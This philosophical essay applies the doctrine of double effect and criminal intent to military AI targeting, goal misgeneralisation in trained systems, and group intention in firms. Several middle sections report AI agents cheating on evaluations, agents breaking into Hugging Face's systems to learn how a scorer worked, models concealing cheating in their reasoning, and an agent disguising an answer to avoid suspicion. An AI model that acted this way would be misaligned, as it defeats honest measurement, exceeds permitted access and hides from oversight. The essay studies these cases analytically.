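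B. also said that on days without enough targets, officers lowered the minimum rating for an attack. An army with bombs to spare might reasonably attack militants it had previously thought too unimportant, so Rehak goes too far in inferring that the targets never had any real basis. But lowering the minimum also added people who were less likely to be militants. Double effect requires an intended good effect, and if officers lowered the minimum mainly to keep the aircraft busy, it is unclear what good effect they intended.

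### The war crime of attacking civilians

The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to direct an attack intentionally against civilians. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that this crime does not require a particular result, so an attacker can commit it even if he misses. Double effect similarly assesses what a person set out to do. A separate crime in the statute covers attacks that cause excessive harm to bystanders.

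Article 30 of the statute generally requires both intent and knowledge. Under the statute, a person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. This is broader than intention in double effect, because it would cover a tactical bomber who is certain that children will die. But it excludes someone who foresees only that a harm might happen and accepts the risk, a state of mind that lawyers call *dolus eventualis*. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the court kept to this strict reading in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader.

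On that reading, an officer who knew only that each name had a one-in-ten chance of being wrong probably lacked the required intent. A prosecutor might have a better case against the person who approved the list, since he could be almost certain that some strikes would hit civilians. That person could answer that he directed every attack at militants and that the mistakes were failures to carry out his policy.

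In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), the legal scholar Marta Bo considers whether accepting a known risk could be enough. According to the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, she finds that even this lower standard would often not be met when people work with machines, because autonomy in targeting changes the conditions in which they think and decide. For example, an operator who trusts a system completely may never realise that it is about to hit civilians, and she can't accept a risk she hasn't noticed. B. said that Lavender "did it coldly" and that this made things easier. Such distance from one's own act, which some writers call a moral buffer, may make risks easier to overlook. Even so, Bo's *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) disputes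 the idea that mistakes in war will always leave gaps in accountability.

Ohlin (2016) argues in *The Combatant's Stance* that a commander can be liable for what an autonomous weapon does whether or not the weapon is a culpable agent. International law already holds people liable for crimes they commit through others under their control, as Adolf Eichmann used a bureaucracy to carry out the Holocaust. This form of liability avoids a difficulty that *Rethinking SLIC* raises about command responsibility, a separate doctrine that makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes. If a robot cannot have a guilty mind, the commander may have no subordinate's crime to answer for.

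But Ohlin doubts that international criminal law can deal properly with a commander who deploys a weapon recklessly. Many national courts can convict a reckless killer of manslaughter, a less serious crime than murder. International law has no equivalent, and so no fair label for what such a commander has done. Under double effect, his act is wrong if the risk he took was disproportionate, whether or not the law has a lesser crime to charge him with.

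### Not knowing what the system will do

A commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do seems to meet the intention condition too easily. He can't intend to hurt the people at a market if it never occurs to him that a drone might shoot them. The less he understands the drone, the fewer harms he can foresee or intend, so double effect would seem to favour commanders who use weapons they do not understand. Gaeta describes a similar problem in the law, where users may lack the knowledge required for a crime because nobody can foresee everything such a weapon might do.

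Like Leveringhaus, Miller holds leaders responsible for deploying a weapon that they knew, or should have known, was unpredictable. He also appeals to a precautionary principle, under which knowing too little about a weapon to tell whether it will target civilians is itself a reason for caution. He doesn't think unpredictability always rules a weapon out. A short-range drone with a small explosive charge might be acceptable in trench warfare if all the civilians left long ago.

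A soldier throws a grenade into a dark cellar without calling out to see who is there, and kills a family sheltering inside. He did not intend to kill them, and his ignorance does not change that, but acting in ignorance was wrong. He can't defend their deaths as proportionate, because he never considered how many people might be in the cellar, and he needed a reason serious enough to justify the range of things that might have happened.

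It also matters why the operator was ignorant. The officers who used Lavender reportedly did not have to look at the intelligence behind a name, even though it existed, because looking would have taken too long. Someone decided that they could do without it, and according to +972's sources, the army knew that so little supervision would not reveal the system's mistakes. An officer who did not know that a man was a civilian may be partly excused, but the officer's ignorance does not excuse whoever wrote the rule.

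A commander who refuses to read a drone's test reports because he fears he would have to ground it is in the same position as engineers who avoid testing it near a crowd. We can treat him as having foreseen the injuries it causes, but not as having intended them.

### The convoy drone's commander and operator

The convoy drone's commander wanted the convoy to arrive and did not rely on hurting anyone, so he meets the intention condition. Whether he acted permissibly depends on what he knew about the drone and how much the convoy mattered. He knew he was sending an armed machine past a crowded market and that it had some freedom to choose its methods. If the trucks were carrying furniture, he should have waited until the market closed. If they were carrying vaccines that a hospital needed within the hour, he had a much better reason to take the risk, but he should still have asked how the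 drone behaved around crowds.

Suppose the commander had also set a limit like those in Gaza, allowing the drone to fire whenever it expected to hurt no more than five bystanders. This would not have protected the people at the market, because the drone needed to hurt only a few of them to make the rest run. A human officer who follows such a limit has his own purpose in each attack, and harming bystanders usually doesn't serve it. But the drone's training gave it no reason to avoid hurting people within the limit when their injuries were useful. The commander would have meant to permit some harm as a side effect, but in practice he would also have permitted harm as a means. To prevent this, he would have had to restrict why the drone could hurt people as well as how many it could hurt.

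The operator launched the drone to protect the convoy, and she had no plan to hurt anyone either. But she might have had a chance to intervene that the commander and the engineers lacked. Suppose that she was watching through the drone's camera, saw its gun turn towards the crowd and had a few seconds to stop it. If she assumed that it had found a gunman, she made a mistake, perhaps a careless one. If she was too slow, she did not intend the injuries. But if she let the drone continue because she realised that shooting would clear the road, she adopted the injuries as a means. She would then have been in the terror bomber's position, even though she only refrained from stopping the drone.

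It is less clear whether this would be a war crime. Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* describes a similar case of Bo's, in which a weapon programmed to attack military targets such as tanks instead attacks a bus full of civilians. Bo asks whether failing to stop it is a crime. Opinio Juris explains that the law seems to treat an omission as committing a crime only where the crime is defined by its result, whereas the Rome Statute defines unlawful attacks by conduct. Double effect applies to omissions more easily than the law does, since a nurse who withholds an antidote so that a patient will die plainly intends the death.

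If the drone fired without warning, the operator's only real choice was whether to launch it. She probably knew less about the mission then than the commander, and less about the drone than the engineers. Advocates of "meaningful human control" want operators to have more than this nominal power to refuse. But once the first shots had made the crowd run, she could see what the drone was doing and what it achieved. If she then let it fire again, she could no longer claim ignorance, and we would have to ask whether she wanted the road cleared that way.

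## What if the trained system pursues a goal its designers did not specify?

The convoy drone's tendency to fire into crowds came from its training, which was unlike giving orders to a pilot. A training program adjusted the drone's behaviour using the engineers' specified objective, which was the reward for arrivals minus 0.1 for firing. The learned goal, the outcome that the trained machine's behaviour actually aims at, can differ from this objective.

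### From a written objective to behaviour

The drone chooses its actions with a neural network, a very long calculation containing numbers that the training program can change. The network takes in camera images and produces a probability for each possible action. The numbers start out random. Suppose that at first the drone fires half the time when it meets a roadside crowd. The average reward is 0.8 for trips when it fires and 0.6 for trips when it holds fire, so the overall average is 0.7. After each trip, the program compares the reward with that average. If the reward was higher, the program changes the numbers to make the drone slightly more likely to do the same again, and if it was lower, slightly less likely. The reward from a single trip can be unrepresentative, but over thousands of trips the drone becomes more likely to fire.

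The program uses the reward only to make these changes. The drone receives no information about what the reward is for, and after training it can fly without anyone calculating a reward. So if two goals would have produced the same actions on every training trip, the rewards cannot favour one over the other.

Suppose every roadside crowd in training stood beside the road the convoy was about to use. One drone might learn to get convoys through, and another might learn to clear people off roads. They would act alike on every training trip and earn identical rewards. Their behaviour would differ only later, perhaps when a crowd gathered by a road after the convoy had gone another way. The road-clearing drone would shoot, but the drone that had learned to get convoys through would not, because shooting would incur a penalty of 0.1 and gain nothing. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*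 (2026) proves that a system trained in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may pursue the wrong one elsewhere.

Which goal a system learns depends on things the engineers never wrote down, including the order of its training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 simple agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Most of the agents learned to pursue one object in the first stage of training and another in the second. When Brown and Young later offered the agents pairs of objects they had never had to choose between, goals from the first stage still influenced their choices. If the two training objects shared a colour or a shape, reversing the order of the stages could significantly change what an agent ended up pursuing.

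Chance may also affect which goal a system learns. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), researchers trained language models to play bargaining games, repeating the training with different random starting points. In one game, two runs settled at the reward a player earns by never cooperating, while the others learned to do better. But those two runs eventually broke down for technical reasons, so their low rewards may reflect faulty training more than a different goal.

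The drone in the market incident may have been pursuing the objective its engineers specified by a means they hadn't thought of, since firing earned it more of the reward they had written down. Researchers distinguish this fault, in which the written objective omits something important, from one in which the objective is correct but the system learns to pursue something else. The two drones in the example above fire at the market for different reasons, which bear differently on double effect.

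### The CoinRun experiment

The standard demonstration that a correct objective can produce a wrong goal comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent whose only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. They trained it for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, and in every level the coin was at the far right, against a wall.

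They then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to move right, which in training had always led to the coin. An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often, so collecting coins does not by itself show that an agent is seeking them. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 per cent. The follow-up suggests that this small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

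When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the experiment, reports that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Such small changes are not always enough. In a maze game where the prize was a piece of cheese, agents kept heading for the top right corner until the cheese had appeared in a fairly large region around it during training.

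Another of their games bears more closely on double effect. The agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and it needed keys to open them. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, though it had no use for half of them. Collecting keys had been a means to opening chests, but the agent now collected them as though they were worth having for themselves. Similarly, a drone that fired at crowds to let convoys through might come to fire at crowds when no convoy needed it.

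Designers would find it difficult to predict which goals even these small systems, playing simple games, will learn to pursue. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to find a yellow line. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89 per cent of trials, so it went by colour. Brown and Young's agents, in somewhat similar mazes, tended to go by shape.

### Models that pursue a score

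Researchers have since produced the same fault in a language model by training it on multiple-choice questions whose right answer was always option A (*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, 2026). The model was rewarded only for right answers, but it learned to choose by position.

Most recent evidence about current models concerns a different gap, between doing a task and getting a good score for it. In what researchers call reward hacking, a system raises its score by exploiting a flaw in how people measure success. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated in METR's software tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated in the same way. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of task the model completes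 half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure reliable.

The British government's AI Security Institute also found, in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, that every model it checked in its computer-security tests, across several developers, attempted to cheat some of the time without being prompted to. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than others, which the institute takes to mean that training methods matter a good deal. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the field, includes a comparison that also suggests this. On one test, the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model exploited flaws in 0.6 per cent of cases, while a variant that DeepSeek had trained further by reinforcement learning,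 the kind of training described above, did so in 13.9 per cent.

Not all models behave this way. On *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the source of those two figures, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had an exploit rate of zero. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) gave eight models 20 programming tasks and found attempts to cheat on 18 of them, but its researchers think the cheating previously reported in Claude models no longer occurs in recent ones. Rates also depend heavily on the tasks and their wording, so the rate on one test is weak evidence of the rate on another.

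A model that cheats may not have a learned goal different from its specified objective. If developers rewarded it in training for passing automatic tests, then passing them was the specified objective, and the model may be pursuing exactly that. Its behaviour still departs from its current instructions and from what its developers hoped the tests would measure. The convoy drone similarly earned its reward in a way the engineers would have forbidden if they had thought of it.

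### What seemed to motivate OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, copies of OpenAI's models, working as autonomous agents, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once to test the models' computer-security skills on a collection of problems called ExploitGym. Each agent had instructions to solve its problem by one particular route and a warning that any other approach would fail. OpenAI had not realised that many of the agents had problems that could not be solved by that route.

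Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 700 agents joined the attack. They concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get a pass, and less to find ready-made answers.

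They based this partly on the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer, many also hoped to find solutions, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The main motive seemed to be information about the scorer for around 60 per cent, and solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30 per cent. The agents often recognised that the attack fell outside their task, but very few held back for that reason.

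The percentages are best treated as rough. The investigators had too much material to read, so they had AI agents classify the motives and did not check the classifications closely. Those agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Some of the agents under investigation were also responding to requests from other agents, which they may have taken for instructions. The overall conclusion is more credible, however, because the agents put great effort into satisfying a check that did not exist. They wrongly believed that the scorer would examine how they had reached their answers. An aim of passing, together with that false belief, explains this effort much better than habit would.

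If the conclusion is right, the agents broke in as a means of getting information, which they wanted as a means of passing. The trouble this caused Hugging Face's staff did not help the agents, so it was a side effect. OpenAI wanted an honest measurement of what its models could do, which a false pass would have spoiled, so the agents' apparent purpose conflicted with OpenAI's. The investigators did not examine how training had produced this behaviour, so we don't know whether OpenAI had in effect rewarded passing by any route, or whether the models acquired that goal from a reward meant for something else.

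### Finding out what a system has learned to aim at

One way to identify a learned goal is to change the system's surroundings and see what it does. Moving the coin showed that the CoinRun agent was not pursuing the coin, but did not show whether it was trying to move right or to reach the wall. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

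An experiment like this can rule out a rival explanation, but only one that somebody has thought of. An agent that always moves rightward through walls might be moving away from something on the left. Changing one thing in an experiment can also change others, as in Ward and colleagues' test of GPT-4. Still, there is some reason to think that such experiments reveal stable goals. Brown and Young used some of each agent's choices to score the objects for that agent, then predicted which object it would pick more often in each remaining pair. Their predictions were right about 90 per cent of the time. The scores would not have predicted the choices so well if the agents had merely behaved erratically in unfamiliar mazes.

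A language model's own account is much easier to obtain. Many models write out reasoning before they act, and anyone can ask them afterwards what they did. But AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating, described it as wrong less than half the time, and often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. The experiment with option A suggests why, because its reward separated the reasoning a model wrote from whatever selected its answer. A model could therefore give a sensible explanation for an answer it had chosen by position.

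When a model's reasoning describes a plan to fool a scorer and the model then carries it out, we have fairly good evidence of its purpose. Reasoning that contains no such plan is much weaker evidence of innocence. Developers can make the evidence less reliable by training models to write more acceptable reasoning, since this may teach them to omit a plan without abandoning it. METR approved of OpenAI's decision not to train GPT-5.6 Sol this way. It added that it might worry more about a future model that showed fewer bad tendencies, because the model might have learned to avoid detection.

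The convoy drone writes nothing down, so its engineers might look inside its network, but this can also mislead them. CoinRun's agent had one part that chose actions and another, the critic, that predicted future reward. The critic predicted the most reward when the agent was beside the end wall, whether or not there was a coin. Anyone who examined only the critic would have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall, yet the agent ran straight through it. What a network represents may also have little effect on what it does. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tested how well several versions of a language model had learned to model their evaluator. The version with the strongest signs of having done so, a form of Meta's Llama 3, exploited the evaluator less often than comparable versions, perhaps because its safety training restrained it.

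Researchers have begun to apply such methods to advanced models. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* relays a case from METR in which an agent accidentally saw the right answer to a problem, then made its estimate look less certain so that it would not seem suspiciously precise. An analysis of the network found activity that researchers associate with "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". This fits what the agent did, but people chose those labels, and the activity might accompany a deception without causing it.

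To apply double effect, we need to know what would have changed the system's choice, and experiments on its behaviour test this most directly. Reading the system's written reasoning and inspecting its internals are most useful for suggesting which experiments to run. If the engineers found something in the drone's network that responded to scattering crowds, they could test whether the drone would still fire once the convoy had passed.

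### The learned goal as a malfunction

Someone might hold that only the specified objective reflects an intention, because people chose it, and that any other goal is a malfunction. On this view, the convoy drone's engineers intended convoys to arrive with little shooting, and the market incident was an equipment fault, like the failure of a lorry's brakes. Robillard treats harm that nobody could have foreseen in much the same way. The view has the advantage of attributing intentions only to people, who undoubtedly have them.

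The difficulty is that the drone, unlike a lorry without brakes, lost none of its abilities. It picked out a few people, hit them and cleared the road. Langosco and colleagues distinguish these two sorts of failure by comparing two explanations of a system's path, one in which it pursues a goal and one in which it follows a fixed rule linking what lies in front of it to its next move. In a simple grid, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading efficiently to the wrong place came from a goal-directed system. The probability was about 0.07 for a path that wandered at random after the starting point changed. They constructed these paths as illustrations, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in richer settings, but the distinction is real. Double effect also needs it, because a jammed gun that sprayed the market would have hurt people to no purpose.

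A defender can reply that whether something has malfunctioned depends on what it is for, so a guard dog that learns to bite the postman has malfunctioned even if it bites skilfully. This is a reasonable use of the word, but it undermines the claim that the specified objective carries the intention. Measured against the numbers the engineers wrote down, the drone worked perfectly, since it chose 0.8 over 0.6. If the specified objective carries the intention, it is hard to see why the engineers did not intend the shooting. Calling the shooting a malfunction means judging the drone by what the engineers had in mind when they wrote the objective, which is closer to what the judges in *Quoine* looked for in a programmer. In that case the engineers' plan carries the intention, and the written objective is only evidence of it.

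The view works better for the road-clearing drone. When that drone fires at a crowd after the convoy has gone another way, it loses reward by the engineers' measure, so it has departed from both the objective and the plan. But at the market the two drones behave identically, and it would be strange if the kind of wrong done there depended on what each would do on a road the convoy wasn't using.

### The learned goal as the intention

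On the opposite view, the relevant intention under double effect is the learned goal that selected the harmful act, wherever that goal came from. If the drone represented the injuries and fired because of what they would achieve, it intended them in the functional sense that Ward and colleagues define, and the shooting failed the intention condition. This view allows a distinction between the shooting and the accident with the fragments, even though no human planned either.

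The content of the learned goal also matters. If the drone had learned to get convoys through, it would have aimed at something good but used a bad means. If it had learned to clear roads, it would have used the same bad means for something of no value in itself, and the convoy's arrival would have been a lucky side effect. It would then have failed the requirement to intend the good effect as well as the requirement not to intend the bad one. Someone who saw only the market incident could not tell which goal the drone had learned.

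The main objection is that nobody can obey the prohibition. A terror bomber can recognise what his plan involves and give it up, as double effect requires him to. The engineers cannot give up a plan they never had, and the drone cannot reject its goal for being wrong. If Talbot, Jenkins and Purves are right that moral constraints do not apply to robots, nobody violated the doctrine by having the drone's goal, even though it would have been wrong for a person to have it.

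Someone who accepts this could still say that the learned goal determines what sort of machine people are using. An engineer who discovers that a drone relies on injuries has a reason to withdraw it that she wouldn't have if its shots only occasionally went astray. This is sensible, but it returns the assessment to the engineer and what she does about her discovery. It also assumes there is a definite goal to discover. CoinRun's agent pursued one thing while its critic valued another, and agents that OpenAI gave the same kind of task seemed to have several different motives for the same attack.

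### Answering for the risk

A third possibility is that designers who know training can produce unwanted goals are responsible for that risk, even though they do not intend the result. Like the planners of a long bombing campaign, they would have to take reasonable precautions and show that the remaining risk was worth taking.

How much designers should have foreseen depends on what people knew at the time. An engineer who trained a drone before anyone had studied these failures might have had some excuse for not looking for them, but later engineers do not. The CoinRun result is several years old, and AISI points out that people were reporting cheating in advanced models more than a year before its own study. OpenAI was in a similar position before the Hugging Face attack. It had told METR about incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR published its findings on cheating on 26 June, shortly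 before OpenAI launched the July tests. This shows that agents trying to get round the rules of a test were a known risk, but not that OpenAI could have predicted the attack itself, since about 95 per cent of the agents involved came from a different, internal model.

When drones run copies of the same trained network, they also share any dangerous goal it has learned. Suppose the engineers think that one training run in 50 produces a drone that shoots into crowds. If they trained 100 drones separately, they should expect two dangerous ones. But engineers normally train one network and copy it. The expected number is still two, but there is now a 98 per cent chance that none of the drones is dangerous and a 2 per cent chance that all 100 are. This makes a failure much worse when it happens, but it also makes testing more worthwhile, because engineers can learn about the whole fleet by testing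 one copy.

The right precaution depends on the fault. To prevent the drone from learning to clear roads even when no convoy needed them, the engineers could have varied its training by placing some crowds beside roads the convoy was not using. That would not have stopped a drone that had correctly learned to get convoys through, because shooting would still have earned it a higher reward at the market. To stop that drone, they needed to add the missing penalty for injuries. Neither measure would have taken much work, so the risk they took is hard to justify.

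This gives a plausible verdict on the engineers, but it treats alike two risks that double effect usually separates. One drone might have a 2 per cent chance of having a gun that scatters fragments over bystanders, and another a 2 per cent chance of having learned to shoot bystanders because doing so is useful. If each would hurt the same number of people, those who release the drones impose equal risks and intend none of the harm. Yet someone who thinks it is worse to use people than to harm them as a side effect may feel that the second drone needs a stronger justification.

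If McMahan's argument about the two pilots applies here, the engineers need to care why their drone would shoot only because the reason helps predict how often it would. But that argument relied partly on the pilot answering for his own intentions, which the drone cannot do. The drone's purposes may therefore be an extra reason against releasing it. They are if being used is bad in itself for the people at the market, but not if it is bad only because it shows that somebody presumed to use them.

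## Can a company or an army have the intention itself?

People often say that a company plans to close a factory or that an army means to take a bridge. If such statements are literally true, a group can have an intention of its own, which philosophers call a group intention, and it might intend to harm people as a means even though none of its members did. No engineer, commander or operator planned the injuries at the market, but the company that built the convoy drone or the army that sent it might still have had such a plan.

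### French's argument from decision structures

In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), the philosopher Peter French argues that a company can have intentions of its own. Every company, he says, has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of posts showing who answers to whom and a set of rules, including the company's basic policies, for recognising which decisions are the company's. When people in the right posts follow the rules, the structure combines their separate acts and aims into a decision of the company. If that decision carries out an established policy, French holds that the company acted for its own reasons, and therefore intentionally.

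He imagines executives of Gulf Oil voting on whether the company should join a uranium cartel. Junior staff have written reports on the likely costs and profits. An executive might vote to join out of personal ambition, but the company's reason for joining is that the cartel will be profitable. The company could have this reason even if none of the executives cared about profit.

One difficulty is deciding which rules define a company's acts. If its charter defines them and forbids anything illegal, the company can never break the law. If we go instead by how its staff actually make decisions, we lose the standard that was supposed to separate the company's acts from its employees' private ones. A sensible compromise is to treat a practice as policy when the people in charge know about it and let it continue. Suppose a haulage firm's handbook forbids speeding, but its managers keep setting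 timetables that drivers can meet only by speeding. On this test, speeding is the firm's policy.

Critics also object that a company "intends" things only in a thin sense that would apply equally to a chess computer. This objection matters less here than it might elsewhere, because the definition from Ward and colleagues already applies to some machines. Intention in this thin sense may be enough to show that a group used a harm as a means, though it would not show that the group had a duty not to do so.

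Under French's theory, the army did not intend to hurt anyone at the market. Its policy was to get convoys through, and nobody in charge knew that the drone shot at crowds to do it. If they had known and kept using the drone, the shooting would have become policy, much like the speeding.

### Three directors and a growth plan

An opponent of group intentions can say that French's "company reasons" are a convenient summary of what various people wrote and voted for. Christian List and Philip Pettit try to answer this objection in *Group Agency* (2011). They first point out that majority voting can give a group contradictory views even if each member's views are consistent.

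Pettit describes such a case in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*. Three judges must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the defendant to confess. One judge believes only that the evidence was inadmissible, another only that the confession was forced, and the third believes neither. Two judges therefore favour a retrial, but a majority rejects each ground for it. The defendant gets a retrial if the judges vote directly on whether to order one, but not if they vote on each ground and let those results decide.

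The same thing can happen with a harmful means. Suppose three directors of a video app company vote on a growth plan, and also on whether the plan works only through compulsive use, where people keep watching although they want to stop.

| Director | Adopt the plan? | Does it work only through compulsive use? | Is the firm adopting a plan that works through compulsive use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Yes | Yes | Yes |
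| Beth | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each premise has a two-to-one majority, but only Amir accepts the conclusion. Beth expects people to watch more because they enjoy it. Carla agrees with Amir about how the plan works but doesn't want the firm to adopt it.

In 2002, List and Pettit proved that this problem is general. No procedure can always give complete and consistent answers if it allows members any consistent set of opinions, counts all members equally, and settles every proposition by the same rule, using only the votes on that proposition. To be consistent, a group must therefore give up one of these features, and it may then accept a conclusion that most of its members reject. List and Pettit infer that a group's attitudes are not simply a tally of its members' attitudes. Their theory also relies on functionalism, the view that whether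 something has a mind depends on how it works rather than on what it is made of.

A critic could conclude instead that a board whose majorities contradict each other is just three people who disagree. List and Pettit can reply that a good board notices the contradiction and tries to resolve it, as a sensible person would. Pettit asks in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* whether members of a group should debate the premises and then vote on the conclusion, or vote on the premises and let those votes settle the conclusion. Under the second procedure, the directors would have to acknowledge that the firm was adopting a plan that worked through compulsive use.

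### Whether the firm intends compulsive use

If the firm is an agent that has adopted the plan and believes the plan works only through compulsive use, then it seems to intend compulsive use as a means, just as a person would.

But two resolutions in the minutes don't establish this, because an agent can hold a belief without connecting it to a plan. Bratman's marks of intention are more useful. Suppose a designer suggests that the app should remind people to take a break. If managers refuse because the board has found that growth depends on people being unable to stop, the firm is rejecting options that would interfere with compulsive use, which is one mark of intending it. If they also count how many people try to quit and fail, and adjust the app to keep that number high, they are working to maintain compulsive use, which is another. But if they gladly add the reminder and nobody except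 Carla remembers the second vote, the firm has a harmful plan and a true belief about it, but the harm is not part of the plan.

Looking at what the managers do also helps with the worry that a firm's intentions might depend on how its board's agenda is arranged. If the chair had asked the directors to vote only on the conclusion, they would have denied that the firm was adopting a plan of this kind. It would be strange if the same directors, with the same opinions and the same app, could rid the firm of a bad intention by voting in a different order.

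Directors can also vote strategically. Amir might vote "no" on the second question to keep an embarrassing finding out of the minutes. The board would then resolve, by two to one, that the plan does not depend on compulsive use. Anyone who examined only the firm's official beliefs would find an innocent plan for growth and miss the director who intended the harm and lied about it.

### The individualist reply and Bratman's middle view

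Individualists hold that only people have intentions and that talk of a firm's intentions is shorthand. They can explain the original vote quite well. Amir intends compulsive use as a means. Beth does not, though she should ask why both her colleagues disagree with her about how the plan works. Carla opposes the plan and must decide whether she can help carry it out.

Individualists have more difficulty if the board splits the second question in two. Suppose the three directors vote on whether to adopt the plan, whether it works by getting people to watch for longer, and whether any extra watching would be compulsive. Amir votes yes, yes and no, because he thinks people will enjoy the extra hours. Beth votes yes, no and yes, because she thinks the plan will work by attracting new users and regards any extra hours as a regrettable side effect. Carla votes no, yes and yes. Each proposition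 passes by two to one, and together they imply that the firm has adopted a plan that works through compulsive use. But no director voted yes on all three, and neither Amir nor Beth, who voted for the plan, intends compulsive use as a means.

An individualist can point out that someone still has to carry out the plan, and that a manager who sets out to make people watch compulsively intends that result. But managers can also divide the work, with one team setting a target for hours watched and another testing designs and keeping whichever ones meet it. The individualist must then say that no one intends the harm and that the fault is carelessness. McMahan would probably say the same about the planning office that chose its targets as a terror bomber would.

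Bratman offers a middle view in his work on shared intention. Suppose two people paint a house together. Each intends that they paint it, and that they do so because of both their intentions and through compatible plans. Both know all this. Their plans would be incompatible if one insisted on red paint and the other on blue. On this account, a group can intend something, but the intention consists of connected attitudes in the members' minds, and there is no separate group mind.

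On Bratman's account, Amir and Beth share an intention to make the firm grow, but not to do it through compulsive use, because Beth has no such plan. If they both wanted to make people watch compulsively, they could share that intention even if Amir designed the app and Beth only hid the research about its effects. The account works well for conspiracies, in which each person does part of the work. But on this account, neither the planning office nor the board that took three votes has a bad intention, because their members have no attitudes that could make up a shared one.

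### Companies and machines

The argument that a company has intentions because of how it functions resembles the argument that a drone does. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List observes that companies and AI systems can both be non-human agents that pursue goals and affect people's lives, and tentatively concludes that both could be morally responsible under certain conditions. He suggests regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents or an arrangement transfers liability to someone else.

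List and Pettit argue that a group is fit to be held responsible only if it faces a morally significant choice, can make moral judgements about its options and controls which one it takes. A board can make such judgements, since Carla can propose that the firm drop the plan because it is harmful, and the others can vote for her motion. The convoy drone has no comparable way of considering whether it should shoot. A company might therefore have the duty that double effect describes even if the drone doesn't.

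The directors do the moral thinking for the company, but a resolution can still bind the company after every director who voted for it has retired.

### Adding up what employees know

American courts have faced a related problem about knowledge. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash at once, using several cheques for less than $10,000 each. The bank had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000 but did not report these. The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank as knowing everything its employees collectively knew. Under this instruction, if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and a colleague knew another, the bank knew both. The appeal court approved the instruction and upheld the bank's conviction. It was concerned that large companies divide knowledge among their staff and could otherwise plead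 ignorance of what they were doing.

Under this collective knowledge doctrine, the convoy drone's makers could count as knowing both that crowds scatter when it fires and that it isn't penalized for hurting people, even if no single engineer knew both facts. The usual objection is that knowing two facts is different from knowing what follows from them. No engineer had worked out that the drone would learn to shoot at crowds, and combining what the engineers knew doesn't mean anyone drew that conclusion. The doctrine also risks treating poor communication, which is a kind of carelessness, as knowledge. Some lawyers think the bank's case gives the doctrine little support, because there was evidence that the bank had deliberately avoided learning about its duties.

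Courts have been much more reluctant to add up employees' intentions than to add up their knowledge. For double effect, they are right to be, because even a company that knows everything its employees know between them has only foreseen the harm, and a tactical bomber also foresees harm without intending it.

### Algorithms as part of a company's mind

In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposes looking for a company's mental states in its software as well as its employees. Legally, a company's mental states are normally those of its employees. As companies replace employees with algorithms, fewer employees have the knowledge or intentions that would make a company liable, even though the company may do just as much harm.

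Diamantis draws on the extended mind thesis, the theory that a person's mind can include tools that play a large enough part in how they remember or decide. For example, an address book might be part of the memory of someone who relies on it constantly. Diamantis argues that the law should sometimes treat companies as knowing the information on their servers and intending the decisions their automated systems make.

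This might mean the army intended the injuries at the market. It did if the drone intended them in the functional sense and was part of the army's mind.

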